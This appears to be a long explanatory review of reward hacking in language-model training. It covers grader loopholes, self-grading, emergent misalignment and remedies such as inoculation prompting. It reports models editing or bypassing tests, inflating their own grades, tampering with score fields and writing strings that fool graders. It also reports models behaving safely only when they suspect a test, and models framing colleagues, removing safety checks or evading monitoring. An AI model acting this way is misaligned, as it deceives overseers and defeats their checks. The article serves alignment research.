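Most of the mistakes were mundane. About 36% involved giving full credit for meeting part of a criterion, such as naming a drug without the dose that the rubric also required. In another 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. The remaining 29% were loose matches, where an answer covered the right topic without making the required point. The proportions were similar for both graders and barely changed during training. The model seemed to produce more answers of the kinds that already fooled the grader, rather than finding new ways to fool it.

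To examine the rubric itself, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained under the stronger grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored about one point higher for completeness, but nearly three points lower for conciseness, about one point lower for both relevance and overall quality, and almost one point lower for factual correctness.

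The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to whether it was true or avoided things it shouldn't contain. Suppose a rubric gives nine points for useful content and one for making no false claims. An accurate answer with six of the nine pieces of content scores 7 out of 10, while a rambling answer with all nine and a false claim scores 9. Training would then favour the worse answer even if the grading were correct. The researchers acknowledge that this explanation rests on correlations, and they didn't test whether changing the weights would solve the problem. Their judges of overall quality were also language models, which may have their own blind spots.

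Some model graders accept answers with no content. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) cites studies in which graders accepted a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim to be correct, even though they were comparing answers with a reference solution. A model trained against such a grader can learn to write these strings instead of solving the problem. But checking the grader for such flaws won't show which ones training will reinforce, because that also depends on how often the model produces each string.

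Researchers have proposed several remedies other than stronger graders. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) omits a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the rubric the model optimizes against keeps changing. Neither can help much with a flaw that nobody has thought to write a criterion for.

Developers can also stop training before the damage grows. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a better grader. They had the trained model write answers while seeing the rubric, then calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. If the model is learning the rubric's criteria, seeing the rubric should make less and less difference. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. With the weak grader, the training reward gave no such warning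 because it kept rising until the end of training or very close to it.

### Self-assessment

A model that grades its own work can earn reward by improving the work or by raising the grade. Researchers call the second wireheading, a form of reward hacking in which the system interferes with the measurement of its reward. The term comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively.

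Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove that an agent's best strategy is to give itself the top grade whenever that grade is always available and honest work can't guarantee it. If honest work earns at most 0.8 on average and the top grade earns 1, the agent does better by at least 0.2 in every situation by giving itself the top grade, no matter how much it values future reward.

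They tested this on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with three tasks: summarizing news articles, classifying film reviews and doing simple arithmetic. In one version of the training, the model's own grade was its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but its reward came from an outside measure. A third version had no self-grading. Any difference between the first two must therefore come from using the grade as the reward.

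On summaries, Llama's self-awarded reward rose to about 0.95, while its measured quality (word overlap with a reference summary) was only about 0.05. With outside grading and no self-assessment, quality reached about 0.20. The gap between self-grades and quality was much smaller on film reviews, at about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that vague tasks encourage inflation because honest work is less certain to be rewarded. Inflation didn't always prevent learning, since Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right.

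When their self-grades no longer affected the reward, the models stopped inflating them on film reviews and arithmetic. On summaries, they still overrated themselves by about 0.55. Separating the grade from the reward therefore removes the incentive to exaggerate but doesn't make a model a good judge of its own work. Africa and Ting also warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades for other reasons, such as to influence whether its developers release it.

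### Four games with planted loopholes

A study presented in 2026 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, tested several kinds of loophole in one set of experiments. The researchers built four games, each with a planted flaw, and trained a range of language models on them by reinforcement learning:

- Context-conditional compliance: the model received harmful and harmless requests in different writing styles. It learned to behave safely when the style suggested a test and unsafely when it suggested an ordinary user.
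- Audited self-grading: the model answered a question and reported whether its answer was correct, with occasional audits. When audits were rare, it learned to claim success regardless of the truth.
- Proxy metric gaming: the model wrote summaries and earned reward for word overlap. It learned to copy text that raised the score, at the expense of a useful summary.
- Reward tampering: the model submitted code in a file that also contained a field for its score. It learned to change the score instead of solving the task.

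Rare audits have the same weakness as a monitor that misses most violations: lying can still earn more on average than admitting failure.

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, an article about the study by one of the institutions behind it, reports that the exploits arose in almost every case, although nobody told the models to cheat. In the self-grading and compliance games, models stumbled on the exploit by chance, received reward for it and then did it more often. In the summary game, copying earned reward from the start, so models didn't have to discover the exploit. Performance on the intended task sometimes stayed the same or improved while cheating spread, so a developer watching only the usual scores could easily miss the cheating.

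The researchers also tested whether a model that had learned one exploit would use or discover others more readily. Some exploits carried over, but the study's abstract describes the transfer as "structured but limited". IBM Research describes the exploits as general skills that apply broadly to new tasks. The abstract's more cautious description is the better guide because it comes from the study itself.

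Exploits could also spread by imitation. When the researchers fine-tuned "student" models on the outputs of a model that cheated, the students cheated more. But in several cases the exploits lasted longer in models that had learned them through reinforcement learning than through imitation. This suggests that cheating may be harder to undo when models learn it through reward. Good habits learned through reward might also last longer, though the researchers did not test this in the games.

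### Remedies that failed in the gridworlds

Çağatan and Zhao tested whether a better training method or a more capable model would avoid loopholes in a reward, using their text version of AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of nine small grid games. In five of the games, including the boat race, the visible score differs from a hidden score that measures the intended behaviour. In another of the five, taking a shortcut lowers the visible score only when a supervisor is present.

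They trained models of four sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the games. Before training, the models played all four poorly and showed no comparable gap between visible and hidden scores, but training created one. In the boat race, the visible score of the two larger models rose to about 22, while the hidden score ended near zero, compared with roughly 50 for completing laps. These models had learned the same exploit as GPT-5-mini.

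Five standard remedies failed to solve the problem:

- Larger models: in the supervisor game, the 14-billion-parameter model reached a hidden score of about 25, compared with 10 in the better runs at half that size. But its visible score was still about 15 points higher than its hidden one, and the boat race showed no improvement.
- More precise feedback: the researchers tried a method that rewards individual moves as well as whole games. It made no difference, because the models never tried the safe route and so there were no good moves to reinforce.
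- Prompts to explore: instructions to consider unexplored areas and question the obvious move delayed the exploit in the supervisor game, but the models settled on the same shortcut once they found it.
- A longer memory: showing the model its last ten steps instead of two might have helped it notice that it was repeating itself. It converged on the same strategy anyway.
- A bonus for randomness: a small bonus for less predictable output left the exploits in place, and one ten times larger made the model incoherent.

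All of these change the learner but not the faulty score. In one of the games where the visible score matched the intended goal, training worked well at every size. But in another such game, where the agent had to cross an island without entering the water, most models learned to walk straight into it. Drowning ended the game early, which lost fewer points than wandering without finding the goal.

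The games are a harsh test because the prompts didn't explain the goal or the safety rules, so an agent could break a rule without knowing it existed. When the researchers told one model that hadn't been trained on the boat race to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. A reasoning model from the same family scored 48 with no explanation, so clear instructions helped but didn't account for the whole difference between the models. High scores could also be misleading. In a game about accepting interruption, the reasoning model scored very well because it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked into it.

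### Reward designs compared

The remedies with the best results mostly change what can earn reward, by fixing the grader, restricting access to it, or giving the model an honest alternative to exploiting it.

| Reward design | Loophole | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Flattery, agreement and persuasive mistakes | OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update after adding user ratings to the reward; in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, judges accepted more wrong answers after training | Reward verified correctness where possible; test for flattery before release |
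| Automatic tests | Editing tests, adding special cases or finding stored answers | GPT-5 cheated on 54–76% of impossible tasks in large projects under strict instructions (Zhong and colleagues); about 0.06% of attempts in Claude Mythos 5.1's coding training were rewarded cheating (Anthropic) | Hide or lock the tests; let the model report an impossible task; search for loopholes with capable models |
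| Model-graded rubrics | Partly meeting criteria, padding answers or writing strings that fool the grader | With a weak grader, false credits rose from 39% to 65% of new credits on medical questions (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Use a stronger grader; penalize errors and padding; stop training when real quality peaks |
| Self-assessment | Awarding itself a high grade | Reward of about 0.95 for summaries with a measured quality of about 0.05 (Africa and Ting) | Take the reward from an outside measure |
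| Simple metrics and game scores | Copying text or repeating whatever adds points | Visible score of about 22 and hidden score near zero in the boat race (Çağatan and Zhao) | Correct the score; five changes to the model or its training did not remove the exploits |

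## Does learning to exploit loopholes make a model worse in other ways?

In some experiments, models that learned to cheat on coding tests also became more willing to deceive people or frame a colleague. In others, models cheated often but otherwise behaved much as before. The worry comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Researchers have repeatedly produced this effect by training models on insecure code and bad advice.

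### The original finding

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples. In each one, the user asked for ordinary Python code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

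The original study had two controls. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, it gave the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither control made models broadly misaligned on the standard test questions, so the insecure code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the effect depended on whether the assistant's behaviour had an innocent explanation.

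Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment with four models. GPT-4o rated their answers to open-ended questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
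| Qwen3.5 397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The two Qwen models also lost 5–11 points after training on secure code, so some of their decline may come from fine-tuning itself.

The effect extends beyond code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. All eight produced broad misalignment. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice.

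Reinforcement learning can cause broad misalignment too, not just imitation. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and it became misaligned. The model couldn't have copied a malicious style from the reward, as it might from bad examples, because a reward is a single number. The researchers concluded that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it.

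Reward hacking is less clearly bad than these. A good assistant would have no reason to give dangerous medical advice, but someone might write a program with special cases for the test inputs either to cheat or because they thought passing the tests was the whole job.

### Models that imitate cheating

The simplest way to study the effects of hacking is to fine-tune a model on examples of it. Taylor and colleagues did this in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), using short invented conversations in which an assistant exploits flaws in how its work is graded, often on tasks that have nothing to do with computers. According to the summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models went on to hack unfamiliar tasks, including some that were more realistic and some that called for more blatant cheating. Some of the models, but not all, also became misaligned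 in other ways.

Another experiment tested whether models that learn to cheat in ways that do little harm will also cheat when it does serious harm. The researchers used a language model to write nearly 9,000 scenarios that explained how the reward would be calculated and made clear that the available hack was forbidden. In one, a drone surveying a warehouse after a fire earned a point for each hot spot it recorded. No hot spots were left, but the drone carried a torch that could create them. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on hacks that did only minor harm raised its rate of successful hacking from 28% to 78% on tasks where hacking required serious harm. Fine-tuning it only on tasks without oversight raised the rate from 23% to 50% on tasks where hacking required evading oversight.

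These are large increases, but the scenarios all had a similar structure, so the model may partly have learned to exploit that format. The tests also offered a reward for every harmful act, so they show that a model may do more harm to get a reward, but not whether it becomes malicious when it has nothing to gain.

Wang and colleagues looked for that wider change after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programs that altered, skipped or hard-coded their tests. On their main test, 44 questions designed to draw out malicious or unethical answers, the model scored 0% for misalignment. However, compared with a version trained on honest programs, it was more likely to:

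- state answers confidently when finding them required tools it didn't have
- remove safety checks that got in the way of its task
- invent facts about events after its training data ended.

So the cheating did spread, but as dishonesty and carelessness about oversight, without the open malice that bad advice produced.

### Models that learn to cheat by reward

Developers worry most about models that try hacks during reinforcement learning and are rewarded for them, and fine-tuning only approximates this case. Wang and colleagues also studied a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. A weak grader failed to notice when the model changed the tests, and by the end of training it was cheating on about 80% of tasks. They compared it with a version trained on the same kinds of task with a stricter grader. That version almost never tried to cheat. Both scored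 0% on the main misalignment test, but deception about tools and sabotage of oversight increased during training in the cheating model and decreased in the other. Because the models differed only in their graders, the change probably came from the hacking rather than from coding practice in general.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported much broader effects in models that had learned to hack coding tasks from its production training. The effects included sabotage of safety research and cooperation with malicious actors. Outsiders have no access to those models or tasks, so the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open ones in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). The researchers trained two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models on programming-contest problems with three loopholes. The models could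 exit before the tests ran, change the test settings, or return an object that counted as equal to anything.

The models learned about these loopholes in one of two ways. In the first version, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In the second, the prompt didn't mention the loopholes, but the models had already trained on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts that described them. All four models learned to exploit the loopholes in the first version, but only the Olmo models did in the second.

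Golechha and colleagues then gave the models six misalignment tests and averaged the results. The most misaligned models in the first version scored 4.0–6.4%, and the Olmo models in the second scored 5.7–12.8%. Much of this came from one test, Frame Colleague, in which the model is an assistant at a trading firm and learns that the board will expand its role if one more human manager is caught breaking financial rules. The model can then invent a violation. The model with the 12.8% average misbehaved in 65% of trials on this test, but averaged about 2.4% on the other five.

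A second run of the same model, differing only in its random seed, misbehaved in 39% of Frame Colleague trials. The comparison model, trained on the same tasks with the loopholes closed, had also become slightly more misaligned. The increase was clearer in the larger Olmo model. GPT-OSS 120B barely changed in the first version, and its misalignment fell when the researchers combined the documents with the prompt.

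These averages look small, but the classic effect also looked small in these models. When Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned the larger Olmo model on the original insecure code, its average rose by only about 4 percentage points, so hacking did about as much damage as insecure code. Either these models are hard to misalign, or the tests, which the researchers had made stricter to avoid false alarms, miss much of the change.

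Arun Jose and Julian Stastny of Redwood Research found a more consistent effect in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, and included hints about the loopholes in the prompt. Runs that learned to cheat eventually did so nearly 100% of the time. The researchers measured misalignment as the average of ten scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. Eight came from an automated auditor that improvised scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. The other two came from Frame Colleague and a test in which the model could use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a monitoring system. Five cheating runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Misalignment increased as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to.

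Joey Yudelson and Vladimir Ivanov found almost no such effect in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, on a much more varied set of coding tasks. No prompt or document described the loopholes, so the models had to find them by trial and error. GPT-OSS often reasoned about how to solve a problem and then wrote something like "let's cheat". In one set of tasks, it learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, including a chess match against a strong program.

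Yet on the six tests that Golechha and colleagues had adapted, both models scored close to zero before and after training, except that Kimi sometimes failed the monitoring test both times. The automated auditor found no significant change in GPT-OSS. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to provoke misalignment by adding warnings to the training prompts that hacking was evil and the model must never do it. Cheating fell briefly and then rose again, but the models' behaviour elsewhere didn't change.

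Some models that learn to cheat on certain coding problems rarely cheat on others unless asked to. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* introduced about 750 problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Qwen 3 models learned to cheat on them very slowly under reinforcement learning, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. The researchers then fine-tuned several models on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to find exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded about 35% of the time. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in under 5%, so it had learned how to cheat without becoming much more inclined to.

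EleutherAI didn't test for wider misalignment, but Costa and Vicente found that Qwen models much larger than EleutherAI's became clearly misaligned after training on insecure code. Together, the two studies suggest that a model family can resist one kind of spread of bad behaviour but be vulnerable to another, although the difference in size could also explain the different results.

### What might explain the disagreement

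The four sets of reinforcement learning runs on open models differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Model | How the model learned of the hacks | Wider misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B and 32B | From the prompt or documents | Inconsistent and mostly in one or two tests |
| Golechha and colleagues | GPT-OSS 120B | From the prompt | Minimal |
| *Shallow Beliefs* | Llama 3.3 70B | From the prompt, with documents in some runs | Clear, and greater with documents |
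| Yudelson and Ivanov | GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 | By trial and error | Almost none |

**Imitation or reinforcement learning.** GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 can become misaligned, as they did when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them to imitate insecure code. The comparison with reinforcement learning doesn't show that the training method made the difference, because the models also learned different things. The OpenAI experiments help separate the two factors, and in those models at least, the content mattered more than the method. Bad advice caused broad misalignment whether the model learned it by imitation or by reward, while learning to cheat on tests caused none on the main misalignment evaluation with either method.

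**Documents about hacking.** Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that reading about reward hacking beforehand might teach a model to treat it as a single trait and associate it with malice. Such documents can't be essential for misalignment, since the Llama and Olmo models became somewhat misaligned without them. But the prompts in those runs described the hacks, which may have had a similar effect.

The documents can also increase misalignment on their own. Golechha and colleagues found that they did so in the larger Olmo and GPT-OSS models before any reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. They hoped to weaken the link between cheating and misalignment, but the four runs in which the model then learned to cheat had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, all above the highest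 score without the documents. Some of the increase was present before the model learned to cheat.

**Earlier safety training.** When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward bad advice, a version of o3-mini without safety training became much more misaligned than the normal one. They saw no such difference when they fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, so its starting habits may matter more than they do in fine-tuning. Earlier safety training could therefore help explain why GPT-OSS, which OpenAI had already fully trained, changed less than the Olmo models, which had not finished their usual training. But Llama 3.3 70B had also been through its developer's later training and still became misaligned. To settle this, researchers would have to teach the same hacks to versions of one model that differ only in their safety training.

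The variety of hacks may affect whether a model gets worse in other ways. In Golechha and colleagues' tasks, a model could memorise a few tricks that always worked, whereas Yudelson and Ivanov's tasks required many different ones. Yudelson and Ivanov speculate that a model with one reliable trick comes to treat cheating as part of its identity, while a model with many just learns a set of techniques. They acknowledge that they thought of this explanation after seeing the results, and that their training may have been too weak.

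Golechha and colleagues lean towards nearly the opposite view. They suspect that the unfaithful reasoning they saw with a stronger drift penalty reflects memorisation and leads to less misalignment. Neither group tested its explanation directly.

A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's report says that several private attempts to produce emergent misalignment by rewarding hacks failed and were never published. If that's right, the effect is less common than the published studies suggest.

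### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

But a model can pass the usual tests and still be misaligned in particular contexts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for poisoned fish dishes. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, however, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

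The same thing happened when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they told it to put its answers in a Python template, the rate was 25%. With the template, the rate was still about 22% when only 20% of the mix was insecure code.

Models are usually rewarded for a few hacks and many more honest solutions during training. A model may therefore be more likely to misbehave in contexts like those of the hacks than to become malicious everywhere. Another commenter asked whether Yudelson and Ivanov had tried test questions framed like their training prompts. Their null results are good evidence against general malice, but weaker evidence against bad behaviour that appears only when a task resembles the ones on which the model learned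 to cheat.

### The persona account

The leading explanation of emergent misalignment is that training changes which character the model plays. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out the idea in detail. To predict text well, a model has to learn to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what this character is like, because some characters are more likely than others to respond that way. For example, someone who secretly puts security flaws in other people's code is probably malicious or reckless in other ways too.

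A simplified calculation shows how quickly such evidence could build up. Suppose the model initially gives a 99% probability to an honest Assistant and 1% to a malicious one. An honest assistant would write insecure code 5% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds of malice by ten:

| Insecure examples | Odds (malicious : honest) | Probability of a malicious Assistant |
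|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 : 99 | 9% |
| 2 | 100 : 99 | 50% |
| 3 | 1,000 : 99 | 91% |

If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would be equally likely to write it, so the odds would stay the same. This matches the original control. Inoculation prompting, which asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, relies on the same idea. The numbers are only illustrative, and Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to claim that training is nothing more than this kind of updating.

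The models' internal activity provides good evidence for this account. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They compared GPT-4o's features before and after it became misaligned. The feature with the greatest influence on misalignment was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, so they called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned versions behave better. Names for such characters, including "AntiGPT" and a "bad boy persona", also appeared in the reasoning of some misaligned versions of o3-mini.

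Others have found similar features in open models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models by strengthening single features. They traced the features to web pages with stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant pattern of activity before any harmful fine-tuning, so the pattern is less likely to be just an effect of that training. The model's good character may also weaken as the bad one gets stronger. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features become weaker in misaligned models, and that strengthening them again can restore good behaviour.

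The account fits several results on hacking. Cheating on a test is weaker evidence of malice than giving harmful advice, so it should shift the model's character less. In the GPT-4o model trained on hacks, the toxic persona feature was more active than in the honest version but less active than in models trained on such advice. What a model has read about cheats should also matter. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After the model learned to cheat, it gave many more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Neither the documents nor the cheating had much effect alone. The account also implies that the effects of rewarding good behaviour could spread in the same way, which Jagadeesh and colleagues set out to test.

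Other results fit less well. The documents that approved of hacking should have made cheating look innocent, and Llama defended that view in conversation even under pressure, but it still became more misaligned when it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny think the documents could add a new association but not override the link between cheating and bad character that the model learned in pretraining. If so, a model's stated opinions are a poor guide to how further training will change it.

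The effect of Yudelson and Ivanov's warnings is harder to explain. A character who cheats after being told that cheating is evil should seem worse than one who was never told, yet the warnings made no difference to the models' wider behaviour. The models never mentioned the warnings, so they may have learned to ignore them. One commenter suggests instead that recent training text describes many coding assistants that cheat but are otherwise harmless, so models now associate cheating with that kind of character. This is plausible for Kimi, though the commenter thinks it unlikely for GPT-OSS. But the explanation could fit almost any result if researchers chose the character after seeing it. To test the explanation, researchers would need to predict from a model's internal features which character a hack will strengthen before training the model.

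The context-dependent results are also harder to explain as a single Assistant turning bad. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can learn "conditional personas" and switch between them in response to trivial cues, such as a mention of fishing.

Costa and Vicente argue that harmful training also damages a model's ability to play any character. They had four models answer a questionnaire about moral values in the role of 100 different people. Training on insecure code raised the share of GPT-4o's answers at either end of the scale from 19% to 73%, while training on secure code raised it to 48%. Across the four models, answers by the same character became 75% less consistent after insecure code and 60% less consistent after secure code, so much of that instability comes from fine-tuning in general.

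Reinforcement learning may also produce behaviour that has little to do with any character. Marks and colleagues note that game-playing systems have learned to pursue goals from scratch, without human text, and that much longer reinforcement learning could make language models less dependent on the characters they learned in pretraining. They saw no sign that the character-based account had become less useful during 2025, when such training grew substantially. Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that their models had learned a collection of tricks and a mild tendency to use them. A model like that would show no villainous character when tested for one, but would still cheat when a new task gave it an easy opportunity.

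## Can training limit the harm from loopholes that stay open?

Developers can fix the loopholes they find, but they rarely find them all. Several other methods are meant to limit the harm when some hacks still earn reward. Some make hacking rarer, some stop it from leading to emergent misalignment, and one only makes hacking easier to discover.

| Method | What developers do | What it mainly reduces |
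|---|---|---|
| Repairing tasks | Fix the flaw so that the hack earns nothing | Hacking, and therefore its spread |
| Inoculation prompting | Ask for the hack in the training prompt, then drop the request | Spread, and sometimes hacking after training, but not hacking during it |
| Recontextualization | Have the model write answers under a prompt that forbids hacking, then train as if the prompt had allowed it | Hacking |
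| Trusted directions | Discard the parts of each update that clean training would not have made | Hacking, at least for a time |
| Confessions | Reward an honest report of shortcuts separately from the task | Concealment |

### Repairing the tasks

The most direct remedy is to stop rewarding the hack. Developers can correct the tests, remove the access that makes cheating possible or drop the task, as *A quick list of reward hacking interventions* sets out. These fixes also seem to prevent broader misalignment. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Llama models trained on a version of the coding problems with the loopholes closed ended up less misaligned than those that learned to cheat.

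Finding the flaws takes a lot of work. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run whose developers audited their training environments (the tasks and the software that runs and scores them) before they began, but still had to merge 305 fixes across 114 code repositories during the run. Some public environments gave away the answer. One returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, another left the official fix in the project's history, and a third kept reference solutions on another branch of the code. Others had broken tasks, including problems with no description.

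Flawed tests can also reject correct work. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. At least 59.4% of the tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. This flaw can leave hacks as the only attempts that earn reward, though it isn't itself a loophole. The same paper cites a check in which AI agents looked for hacks in 1,968 command-line tasks and tried to fix them. The agents found that 323 tasks, about one in six, were hackable.

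Capable models can help find loopholes. Xiaomi cleaned up the coding tasks for its model MiMo-V2.6 and then had a "hack agent" attack them. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the agent found many exploits that the clean-up had missed and that the developers hadn't seen during training. The developers tightened the environments and ran the agent again.

However, a hack agent may not be capable enough to find every exploit, as Anthropic learned from its computer-use exercises. Hochberg adds that developers fix the flaws their monitors reveal, so the remaining cheating may be the kind that monitors can't detect.

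### How inoculation prompting works

Inoculation prompting leaves the loophole open and changes the instructions instead. Suppose that trainers have a set of coding solutions that pass the visible test by hard-coding its answer. The method has three steps:

1. The trainers add a request for this behaviour to every training prompt, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case".
2. They train the model on the same flawed solutions. A model that follows instructions would already be inclined to write them when asked, so it has little to learn. In particular, it doesn't need to become a model that cheats on ordinary requests.
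3. They remove the request before people use the model. Asked simply to solve a problem, the model should then write a general solution.

The request matters because supervised fine-tuning changes a model less when the model already gives the training answer a high probability. For each token in an example, training raises the model's internal score for that token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. Suppose a hard-coded answer has a probability of 2% after an ordinary prompt and 90% after the request. The increase in its score is then proportional to 0.98 without the request and 0.10 with it. These numbers are illustrative, but Wichers and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both explain the method as removing the pressure on the model to change in general.

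In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method with supervised fine-tuning in four settings. In the coding test, they trained a small Qwen model on solutions that were all hacks. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before. It had probably learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the bad solutions, without learning to cheat by default. A rival method, which used ordinary prompts in training and asked for general solutions only afterwards, did worse than all four inoculation prompts. Prompts with requests unrelated to hacking also did worse, which suggests that changing the prompt isn't enough by itself.

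The other settings involved a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreement with a user's wrong answers in mathematics, and abusive replies on Reddit. Inoculation reduced the unwanted behaviour in each, but how much depended on the wording. In the mathematics test, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

Before training, trainers can partly predict which prompts will work by checking how strongly each one brings out the behaviour. In four tests, the correlation between this strength and the prompt's success ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The check failed for the small Qwen model, which hadn't yet learned to follow instructions.

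The method has other limits. Trainers must know what the unwanted behaviour is before they can ask for it. Preliminary experiments suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. Inoculation also made two of the six models more likely to misbehave when asked to.

### Blocking the spread but keeping the habit

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) developed the same idea independently in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title. They first tested it on harmless traits, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model used both Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", it answered unrelated questions in English but often still used capitals. The method also worked when each training answer had only one of two traits.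 A model trained on equal numbers of Spanish and French answers replied in Spanish about 60% of the time, but it reliably replied in French when the training prompts for the Spanish answers included the instruction.

They then tried to prevent emergent misalignment caused by training on three datasets: insecure code, examples of reward hacking, and unpopular tastes in art and music. A single prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced it in all three cases. An irrelevant prompt didn't, and neither did one that closely resembled a working prompt but didn't mention the bad behaviour.

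The models kept the narrow habits they had been trained on, even without the prompt. For example, the one trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code. Wichers and colleagues got a different result, probably because their prompt contained a different request. Each request reduces the behaviour it names, so requesting hard-coded answers reduces hard-coding, but requesting malice can leave the hacking in place.

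### Changing prompts during reinforcement learning

Both teams used only supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, a request to hack also changes the attempts that the model trains on.

In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time in training, when their prompts invited them to, but almost never after the researchers removed that invitation. In *Shallow Beliefs*, researchers told Llama models in the training prompt that passing the tests was the only goal and that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The models still learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to.

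According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in the production training tasks where its models had learned to hack. Africa and Holmes (2026) report in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* that the company has since used the method in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

Other results are weaker. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit, perhaps because hacking had caused little misalignment to prevent in most of their models. Africa and Holmes also cite an experiment by Wong and colleagues in which inoculation gave only partial protection against hacking itself.

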